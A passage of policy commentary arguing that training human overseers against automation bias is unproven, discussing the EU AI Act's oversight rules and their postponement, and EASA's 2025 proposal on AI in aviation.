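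These aims are sensible, but awareness of automation bias is not enough to prevent it. Faulty advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan after their 20 hours of training. The Act's oversight rules do not require a trial showing that trained overseers catch more errors than untrained ones. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

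EASA is preparing guidance for aviation that follows the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* outlines the agency's 2025 proposal, which covers AI that assists people or works with them in a team. The proposal applies to systems that learn from data, including predictive models, and EASA intends to extend it later to generative AI, including LLMs. The outline lists guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics, but no requirement to show that training improves anyone's decisions. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build the framework into the rules for each area of aviation, and that would be a natural place to add such a requirement.
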